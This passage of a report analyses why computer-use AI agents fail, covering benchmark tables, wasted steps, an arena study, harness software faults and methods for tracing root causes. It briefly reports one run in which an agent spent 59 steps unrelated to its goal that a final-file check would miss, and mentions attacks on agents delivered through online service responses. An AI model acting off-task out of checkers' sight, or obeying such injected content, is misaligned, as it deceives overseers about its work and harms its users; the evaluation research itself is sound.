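| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | Too few |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 70.2% |
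| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

The order of the top five models means little because each model ran once, and first and fifth place are only about nine tasks apart. The gap between these five and the weaker models is real. MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on the original OSWorld but 28.9% here, and only 10.1% on the unfamiliar versions of Linux.

Pointing looks like a serious limit for MiniMax M3. Its keyboard steps make progress slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its clicks make progress less than half as often as Sol's. In one run it kept missing the X while trying to close a window. It needed 21 steps for each subgoal it completed, compared with about five for Sol.

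The strong models rarely fail at clicking. They are weakest at dragging, which requires two exact points and often some arithmetic, but better dragging doesn't seem to have helped them much. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of productive drags and moves rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, and the share of productive clicks also rose, yet Opus 4.8 completed only about three more tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the best figure for drags and completes far fewer tasks than either. The two Opus versions surely differ in other ways that could have hidden a gain, but if pointing had been holding Opus 4.7 back, we would expect such a large improvement in pointing to have led to more completed tasks than that.

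One reason is that drags are rare. In the runs that people labelled, clicks made up about 60% of steps and pointer moves 2.3%. If Opus 4.7 used the same mix, it would make about eight unproductive clicks and one or two unproductive drags or moves per 100 steps.

Qwen 3.8 27B is an even clearer example of why the table shouldn't be read as a list of causes. Across all action types, 80.0% of its steps made progress, compared with 80.7% for Opus 4.7, but it completed less than half as many tasks. It also took half as many steps per task, so it probably either stopped early or made progress on subgoals it never finished, and more accurate clicks wouldn't fix either problem.

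### How far to trust the table

The progress figures mix grounding errors with planning errors, because a click that opens the wrong menu makes no progress even if it lands exactly where the model aimed. Under the annotation rules, checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress either, which lowers a careful agent's figure. That may explain why only 73.7% of Sol's keyboard steps made progress although it completed subgoals in fewer steps than any other model.

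The judge is also much worse than people at labeling progress, and worse still at judging whether a subgoal is possible. On progress, it scored 74.7 and people scored 94.1 on a version of F1 that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the progress question is partly a matter of opinion. For example, if a step adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, a reader can defend either answer. A five-point gap between two models could easily come from the judge, but the 50-point gap between Opus 4.8's clicks and MiniMax M3's is much harder to explain that way.

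The column for drags is the least reliable. About 390 of the labelled steps (2.3%) were pointer moves, and the published breakdown doesn't list drags separately, so nobody has checked the judge on more than a few hundred drags. The column also combines drags with plain pointer movements, which often change nothing on the screen. Agents may also drag mainly when a task offers no easier method, such as when resizing a picture or adjusting a chart, so a lower share could reflect harder tasks as much as poorer mouse control.

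### Steps spent on subgoals that fail

The same labels show how long an agent keeps trying. Some subgoals are impossible, for example because the menu lacks the option the task names. The team kept these because real tasks contain them too.

| Model | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
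| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Every model spends more steps on subgoals that fail than on those that succeed. This is a problem for MiniMax M3 because it averaged 201 steps per task under a limit of 250, and one impossible subgoal could use up a third of that limit. Sonnet 5 mostly lost time, since it spent four times as long as Opus 5 on impossible subgoals but completed about as many tasks.

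Giving up sooner isn't always better. Opus 4.8 spent fewer steps than Opus 4.7 on failing subgoals, but it also completed fewer of the feasible ones (86.7% against 91.0%). With a few more attempts, it might have completed some of the feasible subgoals it missed.

The figures for impossible subgoals are the least reliable. In the human-labelled runs, agents attempted only about 56 of them. The judge also labelled only 5.1% of steps impossible, compared with 15.3% for people, so it probably counted some impossible subgoals as failures.

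Records also show wasted steps that a final check misses. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal, so a script that inspected the finished files would have given it a full score, but the run included 59 consecutive steps unrelated to the goal.

### Tasks that real users bring

Fixed benchmarks leave out most of what people ask for. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Hong Kong, let users set their own tasks. A user picks a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, opens websites or uploads files, and types a request. One user asked the agent to put a password on a PDF contract, then reopen the file to check that the password worked. Two anonymous agents attempt the same request on identical virtual machines. The user watches both, says which did better, and marks each result as correct, partly correct or wrong.

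The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants, on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025. They convert the votes into ratings. If two agents' ratings differ by d points, the chance that the higher-rated one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Claude Sonnet 4 led with 1167 points. CoAct-1, which mixes clicking with scripts, had 1043, so Sonnet 4 should win about 67% of their matchups, excluding ties. Users marked Sonnet 4's work correct 52.0% of the time and CoAct-1's 41.8%. CoAct-1 had scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified.

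The arena's ranking differs from OSWorld's less than the paper suggests when it describes "striking ranking reversals" between the arena and fixed benchmarks. Of the five agents compared, Sonnet 4 ranks first on both lists and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last on both, and only the middle three change places. CoAct-1 also has only 110 votes, so its 41.8% could be off by several points.

The reasons they give for the differences are more useful than the ranking:

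- **Different tasks.** A language model judged that only 20.7% of 1,000 sampled requests resembled OSWorld's tasks. Users' requests average about 17 words, and many have no single right answer. Finding information made up 42.2% and creating content 31.1%.
- **Different grading.** Users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but understood the request, got partway or recovered from a mistake. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none, and those that asked many did worse.
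- **Tools that don't suit the request.** CoAct-1 did well on technical work such as debugging. On general tasks it often reached for code when clicking would have been better. Its successful runs took about three steps on average.

Some of CoAct-1's low rating may instead come from how users judged it. They watched a replay of the screen, which leaves out much of its work. When a script failed, users saw a bad result without seeing what went wrong, and when a script worked, they saw little to give the agent credit for.

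Wang and colleagues also read failed runs. Besides ordinary misclicks and bad plans, and the badly chosen tools, they describe three types of failure:

- Agents lose track over long or repetitive work, such as converting many files or compiling a season's statistics.
- They guess at missing details, such as the location of a file, when they should ask.
- They carry out a clear intention imprecisely, for example by scrolling wrongly, clicking something that isn't a button, or adding text to a field when they should replace what is there.

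The researchers give no counts, so their list doesn't show which causes are most common. The later analysis of OSWorld 2.0 gives the list some support, since agents there also dropped constraints and guessed. But the arena's harness may have caused some of the failures of the first type. By default, it shows an agent only the five most recent steps, so an agent converting a tenth file can't see how it handled the first. A limit of 50 steps also cut runs short. When the researchers cut 100 pairs of runs to 15 steps and had people vote again, the new ranking correlated only moderately with the old one (0.71).

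### Faults in released software

It is hard to tell from benchmark runs how much the harness is to blame for failures, because one team maintains and repairs a single harness. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (October 2026), Shao, Liu and colleagues studied 40 open-source programs in which a language model operates a browser, desktop or phone. From about 2,000 bug reports, they confirmed 99 faults by reproducing them or finding the developers' fixes. For each fault, they then searched the other 39 programs for the same mistake and reproduced every match, which brought the total to 335 faults.

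| Where the software went wrong | Share of the 335 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It gave the model a wrong, outdated or incomplete picture of the screen, or tied a target to the wrong place | 26.3% | A program always told the model that the screen was 1920 by 1080, whatever its real size |
| It went ahead with a step that was invalid, badly timed or going nowhere | 55.5% | An agent asked to scroll 200 pixels, and the software scrolled 500 |
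| It reported a result that no longer matched the screen | 18.2% | The software reported that a key press had worked before the screen had updated |

In 39 of the 88 faults in the first row, a target was tied to the wrong place. In 35, elements or results that didn't exist were accepted as real, and in 14, something the agent needed to know was hidden from it.

Several of these faults would look like the model's mistake in an ordinary record. In UI-TARS-desktop, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked the send button at the right coordinates, but the program's transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message wasn't sent. An annotator would see only a click and no progress. In another program, a dropdown list closed each time the harness took a screenshot, so the agent got stuck reopening it. An annotator would probably label that run a planning failure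 or conclude that the agent doesn't learn from its attempts.

Such faults can also go unnoticed, because in 119 of the 335 cases the program behaved wrongly without crashing or showing an error message.

Shao and colleagues counted only faults in the software layer between the model and the screen, so all 335 are software faults by definition, and the 26.3% is not the harness's share of all agent failures. Their search across programs also counted common mistakes repeatedly, so the percentages reflect how widespread a mistake is more than how often it makes a task fail. They also counted a fault against the software when it failed to catch a model's error. For example, the model in AppAgent, which operates phone apps, asked to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements, and the software should have rejected the request.

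The study does show that the problem is common, since nine in ten of the programs had at least two different types of fault. The programs averaged about 72,000 lines of code and most were less than a year old, so the commercial harnesses from the large laboratories may well be better. But Anthropic has fixed a zoom bug, which suggests that those harnesses have such faults too.

### What a failure label can prove

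Anyone trying to identify why a run failed has to choose among many errors. In the spreadsheet task from the start of this report, the visible error is that the agent pressed Ctrl+S and overwrote the original file. The real mistake may have come five steps earlier, when the agent summarised the instruction and left out the word "copy". Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. Researchers therefore need a rule for which step to blame. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) selects the earliest decisive error that the agent never repairs, and excludes later steps that only pass it on or expose it.

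People can apply such a rule fairly consistently. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators traced each of 204 failed OSWorld runs back to the earliest step that introduced a new error. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of runs and on the general type of error in 94.6%. They were checking a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have increased their agreement. The largest type, "task reasoning and control", accounted for 110 of the 204 runs. It covers broken constraints, forgotten information, misjudged progress and failed attempts at correction. Because it combines planning with state tracking, the count doesn't show which of the two matters more. The "cognitive failure" label in the visual memory study was just as broad.

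Readers can agree on the cause of a failure and still be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues reran 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They restarted the agent one step before the labelled error, with the same step limit, and compared different kinds of help.

| Help given to the agent | Failed tasks now completed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Its own diagnosis | 15.3% |
| A diagnosis by an automatic debugger | 28.5% |
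| The human diagnosis | 31.9% |

When the agent retried the 144 failed runs with the human diagnosis, it succeeded in 46, compared with 20 on a plain second attempt, so the labels do contain information. The 20 successes without a diagnosis mean that some of the original failures were partly bad luck. With the diagnosis, the agent corrected the labelled error in 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks, so in at least 29 runs it fixed the supposed root cause and still failed. Those runs had another problem, or the agent made a new mistake after the restart. The diagnosis also included written advice on what to do instead, so the gain reflects both the advice and the label.

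Labels assigned by a model are much less reliable. The same team's automatic debugger agreed with the human labelers on the general type of error in 43% to 61% of runs, depending on the models involved. It identified both the exact step and the detailed type in 3% to 19%. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, Shah reports that the best accuracy at finding the responsible step was about 14%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. *DoVer* (2025) reports that rewriting the instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on that test from 6% to 24%. Several studies of computer-use agents rely on a model to label failures, so the shares they report for each type of failure should carry a wide margin of error.

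Totals can mislead even when every label is correct, because they can reflect how researchers built the test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. A count of failed slider tasks or missed menus can likewise reflect how often the test uses sliders and menus.

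Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should test the claim by restoring a saved state from the middle of the run, changing only the suspect part of the history, and letting the agent continue. Hu and colleagues came close to this for desktop work when they restarted runs and found that agents recover from misclicks far more often than from bad plans.

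Restoring a state exactly is difficult. In a test with no model involved, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them. When the tools had a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored states continued differently from the original run, and at a 20% rate, 20 did. This happened because the saved copies left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. A real desktop has many more details that a saved copy can miss, such as a page that is still loading or a website that has since changed.

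A successful rerun doesn't establish the cause of a failure either. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that the step where a correction works is not necessarily the earliest cause. In the spreadsheet task, telling the agent to use "Save As" just before it saves could make the run succeed, but the agent would still have lost the word "copy" five steps earlier.
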